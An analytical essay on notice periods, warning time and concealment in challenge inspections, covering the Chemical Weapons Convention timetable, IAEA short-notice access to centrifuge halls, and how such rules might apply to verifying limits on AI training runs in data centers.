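# Notice periods, transit times and perimeter rules in challenge inspections, from chemical plants to AI data centers

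## What a notice period is meant to achieve

A challenge inspection is an inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, to settle a specific concern about a treaty violation. The notice period starts when the inspected state (the state on whose territory the inspection takes place) is told which site the inspectors will visit. It ends at an event set by the treaty, such as the team's arrival in the country or at the site. Its length is a compromise, because a state needs time to prepare for the inspectors but could also use that time to remove evidence of a violation.

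The *Chemical Weapons Convention* of 1993, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers, contains detailed rules for challenge inspections. Any member state may request an inspection of any facility or location under another member's control, and has the right to have it "conducted anywhere without delay". The request may only seek to resolve a question about possible non-compliance, and must include the information behind the suspicion.

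Routine inspections, by contrast, are meant to verify the accuracy of what a plant site has declared, according to UK government guidance (2016). For ordinary chemical plants that handle no listed chemicals, the OPCW picks sites by weighted random selection, visits each at most twice a year and gives at least 120 hours' notice before arriving. Five days is tolerable there because inspectors are checking the plant against its own government's declaration. In a challenge inspection, they are looking for something the government denies having, perhaps at a place it never declared.

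States have written short-notice access rules several times. In 1983 a group of countries with gas centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, agreed on how inspectors would enter the halls where the machines run. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, provides for on-site inspections to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, approved a Model Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors complementary access, a right to visit locations beyond the routine inspection points at short notice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added a procedure for disputes over access to suspected sites. Since 2023 researchers have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence.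 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a whole treaty, with an article on challenge inspections. The centrifuge visits are routine and complementary access requires no accusation, so neither is a challenge inspection in the strict sense, but both also depend on inspectors arriving before a site can conceal what they are looking for.

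### Why states want warning and inspectors do not

The case for notice is partly practical. Visitors who do not know a chemical plant can get hurt there, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to give the team a safety and logistical briefing before access. Notice also allows time to find the site's managers, a scale map and the staff who can explain the records.

Protecting secrets takes longer. A factory under suspicion may also hold military equipment or a process design that competitors would want, and inspectors have no need to see either. The usual answer is managed access, a negotiated arrangement in which the inspected state may cover or withhold sensitive things unrelated to the concern. Under the convention, staff may remove papers from offices, shroud equipment and log off computers. They may also restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence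 of listed chemicals and their breakdown products, or ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them. In exchange, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Sovereignty is also a concern, because governments dislike foreign officials searching their territory. In many countries, the site belongs to a private company with legal protection against searches. The convention lets a state consider its constitutional obligations on property, searches and seizures, but the state must still allow as much access as it can and may not use the clause to hide a violation.

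A cover-up would use the same hours as all of these preparations, and often the same staff. From outside, a request for another day looks much the same whether the state is complying or hiding a violation. Inspectors therefore prefer to give little warning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists short-notice inspections among the ways to counter deception, since they make it harder to remove signs of non-compliance before the team arrives.

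Short notice may also constrain a government that is never inspected. If inspectors could arrive within a day, the government has to keep any forbidden programme in a form that its staff can hide within a day, which probably means a smaller or more scattered programme than it would like. That effect depends on other states being willing to request an inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, so the convention's timetable for these inspections had never been tested against a real adversary. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, say that such rights go unused for political reasons, because states do not invoke them when the violator has a great-power patron.

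### The parts of warning time

The notice period is only one piece of the quantity that matters. Warning time is the whole time between the inspected state learning of an inspection and the inspectors reaching the thing they came to see. It breaks down roughly as

warning time = time to entry + transit time + negotiation time.

Time to entry runs from the notification to the team's arrival at the point of entry, an airport or port named in advance where inspectors enter the country and their equipment is checked. If the treaty counts the notice period to that arrival, time to entry cannot be shorter than the notice period. The flight does not make it longer if headquarters sends the notification late enough, when the team is already on its way. A missing visa or a long connection adds hours.

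Transit time is the time it takes to travel from the point of entry to the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state provides the transport, though it has the most to gain from a slow journey. The two sides then negotiate, first over the perimeter (the boundary of the site to be inspected) and then over which rooms, records and samples the team may have. Some of this negotiation can happen while the team waits at the airport, in which case the stages overlap and adding up their lengths overstates the total.

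The time between notice and access can be much longer than the formal notice period. The convention's minimum notice is 12 hours, but access inside the perimeter may lawfully begin as late as 108 hours after the team lands.

Neither end of the interval is exact. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to try consultation before requesting an inspection, so a government that has just answered pointed questions about a factory has a hint that an inspection may follow, even if nobody has yet named the site. Before the interval ends, while the team is still outside, exit monitoring (recording, and sometimes searching, what leaves a site before and during an inspection) can begin. This makes it risky to truck equipment out but doesn't make it any harder to scrub a floor indoors.

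### Comparing warning time with concealment time

Concealment time is how long it takes to remove, destroy or disguise a given kind of evidence. Evidence also has a natural lifetime, the time it would last if nobody interfered with it. Inspectors can expect to find the evidence if

the shorter of concealment time and natural lifetime > warning time.

For a state with nothing to hide, only the natural lifetime counts.

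Suppose a treaty bans a solvent, and inspectors suspect a plant of making it. All the numbers here are invented. The state learns of the inspection 8 hours before the team lands, the drive to the plant takes 3 hours, and the two sides argue about the boundary for 9 more. Warning time is therefore 20 hours. The last two columns of the table are for a case in which the state is guilty and starts hiding evidence as soon as it learns of the inspection.

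| Evidence | Concealment time | Natural lifetime | After 20 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction in progress | 1 hour | 3 days | Gone | Gone |
| Security camera footage | 5 minutes | 18 hours | Gone | Gone |
| Residue in the pipes | 15 hours | Months | Gone | Still there |
| Two-storey reactor vessel | 60 hours | Years | Still there | Still there |

If negotiators halved the notice period from 8 hours to 4, the warning time would fall from 20 hours to 16, and the plant could still flush its pipes with an hour to spare. If they instead kept the notice period and limited the boundary dispute to 1 hour, the warning time would fall to 12 hours, which is too short to flush out the residue. No plausible change would let inspectors catch the reaction itself. With 20 hours of warning, the camera records over its footage even at an innocent plant, so inspectors can't infer anything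 from missing footage.

The same reasoning limits what a negative result can prove. If the team arrives after 20 hours and finds no residue, the plant may never have made the solvent, or its staff may have cleaned the residue away. Finding no reactor vessel is much better evidence of innocence, because the state would not have had time to remove one.

Concealment times are estimates, and they depend partly on preparation, since a crew that has rehearsed will work faster than one that has not. Removing equipment may also leave traces, such as cut pipes or an empty plinth, and the estimate then has to include the time needed to hide them. A cautious treaty designer would use the shortest time that a prepared state could manage.

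### Activity, traces and equipment

The rows of the table fall into three groups, according to whether an inspector hopes to catch an activity in progress, find the traces it leaves, or find the equipment it needs. Activities are usually the quickest to hide, since the site only has to stop them. Equipment is usually the slowest, because it is heavy or bolted down. Traces vary widely, from a computer file that a clerk can delete to chemicals that have soaked into soil.

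In chemistry, all three can be evidence of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent around the perimeter. Its definition of specialized production equipment includes items that an ordinary factory would have less reason to own, such as vessels made of high-nickel alloy and other corrosion-resistant materials, special air filtering, and machines for filling munitions. Inspectors who arrive after production has ended may still find the plant that was used.

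### Data centers, training runs and checkpoints

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers with specialised AI chips, together with the power supply, cooling and cabling to run them. Chips networked closely enough to work on one computation form a cluster. The most important computation for the proposed treaties is the training run, which produces an AI model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, up to trillions of them. During training, the cluster processes huge quantities of data and adjusts the weights slightly at each step, often for weeks or months. Because hardware fails during the run, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. After training, the same chips can run the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

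Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, argue that AI more capable than humans at every cognitive task could cause human extinction, and that developers are not on course to make it safe. Someone who doubts that forecast could still see a use for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also mentions systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and points out that a state may refuse to restrain itself if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same. Training is convenient to limit because the largest projects are easy to notice. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months.

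The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a computation, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, roughly what an Nvidia H100 sustains in training, 1,000 chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days and 10,000 chips in about three. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms will let developers build more capable models within the same limit.

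Applying the three kinds of evidence to such a rule shows a sharp contrast with chemistry. The activity lasts for days or weeks if uninterrupted, but an operator can stop it within minutes and lose little work, because checkpoints save its progress. A chemist who stops a reaction halfway may have to throw away the batch.

Data center equipment stays in place for longer, but finding it proves less. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding 10,000 chips in a building shows whether a company complied only if the rule concerns the chips themselves, as export controls do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspections in which the team compares serial numbers and inventory records with what the company reported to the US government. A company can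 fake even this simple inspection. As an illustration, the paper cites a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China.

For a limit on training, then, much depends on traces such as logs, checkpoints, finished weights and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) ranks the evidence that investigators might collect after an AI incident by how fast it decays. Chip memory decays fastest, since the next request may overwrite it. Logs rank in the middle, checkpoints and weights are relatively stable, and the training data and its history last longest. Logs can disappear without any bad intent. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), on police responses to cyberattacks, notes that organisations regularly rotate, prune or overwrite their security logs to save space and comply with retention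 policies.

That ranking shows how long evidence lasts if left alone, but long-lasting evidence may still be quick to conceal. A checkpoint might stay on a disk for years, yet anyone with the right password can order its deletion. Managed access makes inspection harder still. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect its secrets and inspectors can still examine the pipes, but a data center's computers hold both its secrets and most of the evidence.

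## Two-hour access to centrifuge halls, 1980 to 1983

Mined uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. A gas centrifuge plant raises the share by warming uranium hexafluoride into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes slightly. Pipes connect the centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage sends slightly richer gas to the next. A commercial plant runs many cascades side by side in rooms called cascade halls.

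The same centrifuges can make material for a bomb. Normally each cascade turns natural uranium into reactor-grade uranium by itself. If the operator re-pipes the cascades in series, so that each one feeds its product to the next, the enrichment keeps rising. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates that a cascade built to take uranium from 0.71% to 5.05% would reach 33.6% if fed its own product, and 94% after another pass. The operator would only have to connect pipes between cascades and attach new cylinders to supply the gas and collect the product, without altering any centrifuges.

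Inspectors who stay outside the hall can weigh and sample the cylinders the operator declares, but they cannot rule out that the plant is making highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) inside.

### The argument over entering the halls

Governments with centrifuges did not want foreign officials near them. The design of the rotors and bearings is a commercial secret, and what inspectors learned could have helped another country build an enrichment plant and make nuclear weapons. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, an IAEA official recalls sending an inspector to ask for entry to the enrichment area of the Dutch plant at Almelo, which refused.

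Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, uses released government documents to show that disputes of this kind had delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. To agree on one, the United States, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980, together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority. The British, West Germans and Dutch were partners in the enrichment company Urenco but could not agree among themselves. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle inspection terms for Almelo without them.

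An American paper for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), narrowed 290 combinations of instrument, purpose, location and working method to ten strategies for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. In one, inspectors carried radiation detectors through the halls, at an estimated frequency of weekly to monthly, or quarterly if they could also install fixed monitors there. In another, inspectors stayed outside while plant staff carried sealed instruments around the hall, with devices to prove where each measurement was taken.

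Gordon and colleagues observed that the last arrangement would need no significant notice because the inspector would never enter a sensitive area. The American side, then, saw notice mainly as time to protect secrets. Gordon and colleagues also thought this arrangement was the hardest technically and might not work.

On 4 February 1983 the project settled on limited frequency unannounced access to the halls, combined with ordinary inspections outside them, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The rules were to apply equally to every country with the technology. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, presents limited access as the project's way to make safeguards credible while protecting sensitive information and keeping the burden on operators low.

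### What two hours leaves in place

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) reports that operators agreed to let inspectors into the halls within two hours. The request could come during a scheduled routine inspection or on a random day with none scheduled. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) counts the two hours from when the IAEA notifies the national authorities. The two hours therefore include any slow drive or argument at the gate before inspectors enter the hall. The Additional Protocol sets the same limit for visits to other buildings on a nuclear site where inspectors are already at work.

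Neither paper derives the two-hour figure, and nor do the teaching slides that repeat it, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014). Marvin Miller, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), does explain the general aim. The procedures had to include some surprise, to deter production between scheduled inspections, while respecting the operator's concern about its secrets.

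Two hours fits that aim reasonably well. Staff can cover instrument displays and put away exposed parts in that time. Goldston and colleagues estimate that re-piping the cascades and bringing them to a steady state would take days. If undoing the work takes even a tenth as long as doing it, an operator could not restore the hall before the inspectors entered.

The inspectors look first at the pipes. They compare them with reference photographs, which the plant keeps in a cabinet sealed jointly by the IAEA and the national authorities. They search for cascades joined in series and for undeclared feed or collection equipment. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label the pipes and run them in plain view, so that an inspector can follow each one from end to end.

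Radiation measurements can detect what a visual inspection would miss. The project called for a "go/no-go" instrument that only has to show whether the gas in a pipe is below 20% enrichment. A cascade holds little gas and can settle into a new operating state within hours, so an operator might be able to replace incriminating gas quickly. The test in *Application of the limited frequency-unannounced access strategy measurement technology* therefore has a second phase, which can show whether gas above 20% was there earlier. Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces to collect stray uranium particles. Miller considers this a significant deterrent because a plant can hardly avoid releasing some particles.

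Cylinders are easier to hide than pipework. During the notice period, staff might disconnect an undeclared cylinder from the stations where a plant feeds in and withdraws gas, and move it. To detect this, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras that the IAEA could switch on when it announced the inspection. Even for pipework, the two-hour rule does not apply at all times, because some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so operators there know in advance when inspectors will not come.

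### How often inspectors need to come

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA starts with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.

Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon if it had already prepared everything else. Cochran quotes IAEA estimates of 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for its compounds and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA should detect a diversion in roughly the same time. Its timeliness goals, which it uses to set the frequency of inspections, are one month for highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium. It may relax these goals for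 a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than the conversion times it is based on. He considers those times realistic because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also objects that even a month is too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff must report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before anyone can put pressure on the state. More frequent inspections would address only the first objection.

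Engineers measure a plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both the amount of uranium processed and how far it is enriched. A tSWU is a thousand SWU, and about 5 tSWU is enough to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. For plants of up to about 1,000 tSWU a year, the project expected inspectors to enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year.

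Frequency determines the chance that a visit falls while a violation is under way. If inspectors make *r* visits on random days, and the evidence is present for *T* days out of a possible *T*₀, the chance that at least one visit coincides with it is

P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r.

Boyer and colleagues consider a 1,000 tSWU plant that secretly uses a fifth of its capacity to make extra low-enriched uranium. It would need 19 days to make a significant quantity and might try on any of 351 days. Thirteen random visits would give inspectors a 50% chance of catching it. If the same violation took only three days, 13 visits would give them a chance of about 11%, and they would need 81 visits for a 50% chance.

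The notice period matters because the formula assumes that whatever was in the plant when the IAEA gave notice is still there when the inspectors arrive. If staff can remove it within an hour and leave no trace, 81 visits with two hours' notice will find no more than a single visit would. Even with no notice, inspectors who came once a year would miss most three-day violations.

In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (2010), Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues conclude that unannounced inspections can catch the production of highly enriched uranium only at plants that would need about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity. Only small plants are likely to take that long.

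### Misuse at a large plant

Goldston and colleagues model a plant of 4,000 tSWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. It has eight units of 500 tSWU, each with ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges. In their main scenario, the operator re-pipes one unit so that nine of its cascades feed the tenth, while the other seven units keep making uranium enriched to 5%.

The whole plant makes about 45 tonnes of 5% uranium a month, so seven units make about 39. Each further pass through a cascade yields one part of product for every 11.2 parts of feed, so two passes reduce 39 tonnes to about 310 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or about 12 significant quantities a month. If the operator has also saved ten days' output of 5% uranium, the figure rises to 17. One unit can produce this much because most of the enrichment work is already done when the uranium reaches 5%. From there, an ideal plant needs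 only 1.2 tSWU per significant quantity instead of 5.

Goldston and colleagues call their scenarios only a guide. In them, the operator discards partly enriched gas to save time, and the rate of 17 significant quantities a month does not allow for the days spent re-piping. Even so, a plant working at that rate would make one significant quantity in less than two days. An inspector who visits once a month, at two hours' notice, might find unmistakable evidence of a violation that had already produced enough material for a dozen bombs.

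### Monitors that trigger a visit

Goldston and colleagues propose leaving instruments in the plant and using their readings to decide when to send inspectors. Enrichment monitors on the main pipes of every unit, 24 of them in the model plant, would measure the gas through the pipe wall. Load cells would weigh the cylinders as they emptied and filled. Re-piping a unit means shutting off its normal flow, which the weights would reveal. The operator shares control of the load cells, so Goldston and colleagues also want flow meters under the IAEA's seal.

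To protect commercial secrets, each instrument would send only two bits of data, perhaps every six hours: whether it was working, and whether the plant looked normal or needed a human check. If several independent instruments raised the alarm, the IAEA would call an unannounced visit at two hours' notice, with inspectors stationed near enough to arrive promptly. Continuous monitoring would cut the wait for the next visit from up to several weeks to hours, without changing the two-hour rule. Researchers have since proposed such monitoring for AI chips too.

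An operator could evade all of this by telling the IAEA that a unit was offline for maintenance. The flow would stop, as expected, and the operator could start re-piping. Plants also shut units down for legitimate reasons, especially while starting up, and sending inspectors each time would burden both sides. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the pipework. Remotely monitored seals could protect the ports through which an operator might connect cascades. Cutting new ports would release some gas, which reacts with moist air to form hydrogen fluoride, and lasers could detect that across a hall. Cameras could run software that reports changes to the pipes without sending pictures.

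Several of these devices were still ideas in 2016, and regulators and operators have generally kept cameras out of cascade halls. False alarms would also have to be extremely rare, or operators would lose patience and the IAEA would lose credibility.

Refusing entry would not protect an operator who had set off a real alarm, because the inspectors would report the refusal itself as a serious anomaly. The IAEA's Director General could then call a meeting of the Board of Governors within hours, which Goldston and colleagues regard as a powerful deterrent. That possibility only partly answers Cochran's worry about diplomacy, because the model plant could make about another eight significant quantities if the Board then argued for two weeks.

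## The Chemical Weapons Convention timetable, 1993

The IAEA's two-hour rule applies to plants that its inspectors visit regularly and have already photographed. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also had to cover places no inspector had seen, including military bases. Their timetable is in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which the US government publishes on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. If the state has never declared the site, up to 120 hours can lawfully pass between notice and access, the same as the minimum notice for a routine inspection of an ordinary chemical plant.

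### Before the notice period starts

A state that suspects another of a violation sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It may ask beforehand whether the OPCW is ready to act immediately. The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation, but not the location. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within one hour. The requesting state can withhold the location until the Director-General needs it to notify the inspected state, which he must do at least 12 hours before the inspection team is due to land.

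The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, explains why this is unlikely. Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed, and the inspection also proceeds if the Council fails to meet in time. The vote does not have to delay the team, because the 12 hours can run alongside the notice period if the requesting state names the site at once.

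Holding back the location preserves only part of the surprise. The workshop's experts assumed that the accused government would learn of the request either as a Council member or from one. It would then know what type of site the inspectors wanted to see, and a government with only one secret plant could work out the location from that. It might therefore have warning well before the formal notice.

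### The timetable for an undeclared site

The table assumes that the team lands as early as the convention allows. If the team is late, every deadline after its arrival is delayed by the same amount.

| Hours after notice | Hours after landing | Event | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | OPCW tells the inspected state which site it will inspect | – |
| 12 | 0 | Team lands at the point of entry | Floor |
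| 24 | 12 | Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Ceiling |
| 36 | 24 | Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes an alternative | Ceiling |
| 48 | 36 | Team reaches the perimeter | Ceiling |
| 120 | 108 | Perimeter talks end and inspectors get access inside | Ceiling |
| 204 | 192 | Inspection ends, 84 hours after access | Ceiling, unless both sides agree to extend it |

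The requested perimeter is the boundary the accusing state has drawn. If the inspected state rejects it, the two sides can negotiate at the airport until 24 hours after landing. The inspected state must then drive the team to an alternative perimeter, which has to enclose the whole of the requested one. Talks continue there for up to 72 hours, and if they fail, the alternative becomes the final perimeter. While the inspectors wait, they can watch the exits and take samples just outside the boundary.

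The only minimum in the timetable is the 12-hour notice period, which protects the inspected state from a faster arrival. The other limits are maximums, and the inspected state can finish any of those stages early. The inspected state, which may be concealing a violation, therefore controls most of the warning time.

### What the 108 hours cover

Under the convention, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 36 hours of landing and get access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of landing. People sometimes mistake the 108 hours for the time limit on reaching the site. Neither limit includes the notice period, which adds at least 12 hours.

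The two limits are consistent, since 36 hours of travel and 72 hours of talks add up to 108. But agreeing on the perimeter early does not automatically lead to earlier access. The fictional case in Tucker, which a US Department of Defense official wrote for the workshop, shows how a government could exploit this. In it, the United States suspects a 700-acre chemical complex in an invented country. The OPCW names the site at 4:00 a.m. on 2 July, and four inspectors land at 5:00 p.m., 40 minutes late.

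The next morning, 16 hours after the landing, the government proposes a larger perimeter. Within an hour, the OPCW asks for one change, at a river, but officials keep the advance team at the airport until the other 26 inspectors have landed and the equipment has passed its checks. The two sides settle the perimeter 28 hours after the first landing, four hours past the limit for talks at the airport. After a five-hour drive, the team arrives at hour 33, and its briefing ends at hour 36. The officials then announce that nobody may enter until hour 108, so the inspectors spend three more days outside a perimeter that both sides have accepted.

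If the whole team had landed together and the government had cooperated, the inspectors could have entered about 20 hours after notice: 13 to land, 5 to drive and 2 for the briefing.

According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right of the inspected state, which was controversial. The text of Part X counts against that reading, because it requires access "as soon as possible, but in any case not later than" hour 108. A government that used up the time without a reason would be breaking the "as soon as possible" requirement, though inspectors would struggle to prove it. A government can have honest reasons for delay, such as working out who owns the site. In the United States, officials would also need a criminal warrant for each owner who refused entry.

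### Faster access to declared facilities

If the state has already declared the facility, inspectors must reach its perimeter within 24 hours of landing instead of 36. The declared perimeter is final if the requested perimeter lies within it, unless the inspected state agrees to a smaller one.

At declared weapons stores, weapons factories and most industrial sites that handle listed chemicals, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take at most three hours. Inspectors therefore get access no later than 27 hours after landing, or 39 hours after the earliest possible notice. At laboratories and test sites that a state has declared as former centres of weapons development, managed access must start within 12 hours of the inspectors reaching the perimeter, or 48 hours after notice.

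For this purpose, "declared" excludes ordinary chemical plants that handle no listed chemicals, even though governments declare those plants too. The slow timetable therefore applies to them.

The arrangement gives the most time to the sites where hiding evidence is the greatest worry. A government can prepare in advance for visits to a declared plant, and it has already told the OPCW roughly what is there. At an undeclared military site, officials may have to decide within days which rooms foreign inspectors can see.

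### What a violator could remove in five days

Part X does not estimate how quickly a guilty state could clear a chemical plant. Its exit rules let inspectors search departing goods vehicles, but not people or their private cars. This suggests the negotiators were mainly concerned about a state removing drums, munitions and production equipment, which are hard to move without a lorry. The rules do little to stop people from taking papers off the site.

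A violating state could most safely remove a small stock of filled shells by lorry in the first 24 hours after notice, when it has no duty to record what leaves the site. It could use the remaining days for work indoors, such as flushing pipes. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions. He expected a pattern of anomalies instead, such as purchases of raw materials that did not match the plant's stated output.

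Some chemical traces would outlast any of these delays, including the 120 hours between notice and access. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. Chlorine, however, evaporates and disperses so quickly that investigators may find little or no physical evidence of an attack unless they arrive soon afterwards.

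The village shows how long traces can survive in the open, but not how well they would survive a deliberate clean-up. A bomb scatters its contents over soil and rubble that nobody is likely to wash, whereas a factory keeps most of its chemicals inside steel vessels, and its staff know which ones to rinse. But a factory may have handled far more of the chemical than one bomb contains, and residues can collect in places such as ventilation filters. Five days is probably enough to clean the obvious surfaces. Whether everything can be cleaned in that time depends on the plant, and neither source gives a figure.

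Outside the challenge procedure, a state can get much more than five days before inspectors arrive, as Syria did at its Barzah research centre. The Executive Council had ordered inspections there twice a year. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that a team would come ten days later, then postponed the visit until 25 February, citing security concerns. Greengarden suspects that Syria could have used those five weeks to move any chlorine cylinders. Two later inspections found no listed chemicals in their samples, but this is little evidence about chlorine, which is not on the convention's lists and has many lawful uses.

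### Using the 84 hours

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours. In Tucker's account, the inspectors would work in shifts, with eight hours of inspection, eight of reports and support work, and eight of rest. The team would also have to keep some people at the gates.

Laboratory work takes up much of the inspection time. The OPCW's portable laboratory takes four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test. Inspectors who want results before they leave should collect samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which means within the first 36 hours. The fictional complex had about 50 structures, but the OPCW estimated that a team could analyse at most seven samples on site: two of soil or surface wipes, three of liquids and two of waste water.

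The inspected state can also negotiate over the use of "blinding" software, which hides part of the analysis results to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the instrument shows only whether a chemical from the most restricted list is present, without identifying it. A chemist then cannot tell a full match from a partial one, or whether the machine is working. The software would also miss a new nerve agent not yet on the lists. The team could send a suspicious sample to an outside laboratory, but the results would take longer.

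Even a residue that lasts for years may go undetected if the team samples the wrong pipe. This is one reason the workshop's experts wanted precise intelligence about which buildings to enter first. In their fictional case, the government let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, sent nearly all the staff home and refused samples from drums of apparent waste. When the 84 hours ended, the inspectors had found no listed chemical and still had several unanswered questions.

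### Practice inspections

By 2002, at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. The teams had only about ten people, while the workshop's planners thought a large chemical complex would need 30. The trials therefore did not test whether the OPCW could move a full team and its equipment on time.

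Practice inspections showed where a team was likely to lose time. Greengarden cites a 2011 OPCW exercise in which the perimeter negotiations were among the hardest parts. According to Tucker, checking every piece of equipment at the airport could take four to six hours. In a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. At US military sites, hosts tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible.

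British officials concluded from their own trials that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if staff prepared it carefully. This weakens the case for a long delay, at least at sites with a plan ready. The officials advised inspectors to visit the most suspicious areas first, because "every second counts".

The closest the timetable has come to a real test was after the chlorine attack on Douma, in Syria, on 7 April 2018. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission five days later, under a different procedure. Explosives, a hostile crowd and other dangers kept the team out of Douma until almost a week after it arrived in Syria. A challenge inspection in a war zone could miss the 108-hour limit for the same reasons, even if the government did not obstruct it.

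The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. Sixteen people attended a practical workshop on them in December 2024, and 13 inspectors rehearsed complex cases with live chemical agents in May 2025. The organisation reported that it had maintained its readiness, but that a seven-year limit on inspectors' employment made it hard to retain their skills. Money has since become scarcer. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of unpaid US contributions.

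### The record of non-use

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection by the end of November 2026, more than 29 years after the convention entered into force. The latest explicit statement that there had been none came from the OPCW in July 2025. In the two prominent disputes since then, governments have requested clarification, which is a milder procedure.

The first dispute concerns Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in February 2024. Five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned him there with the toxin epibatidine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In March 2026 they asked the Council to obtain an explanation from Russia. France (2026) told the Council that Russia had ten days to answer. Russia replied after eight days, and France wrote again in May, according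 to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

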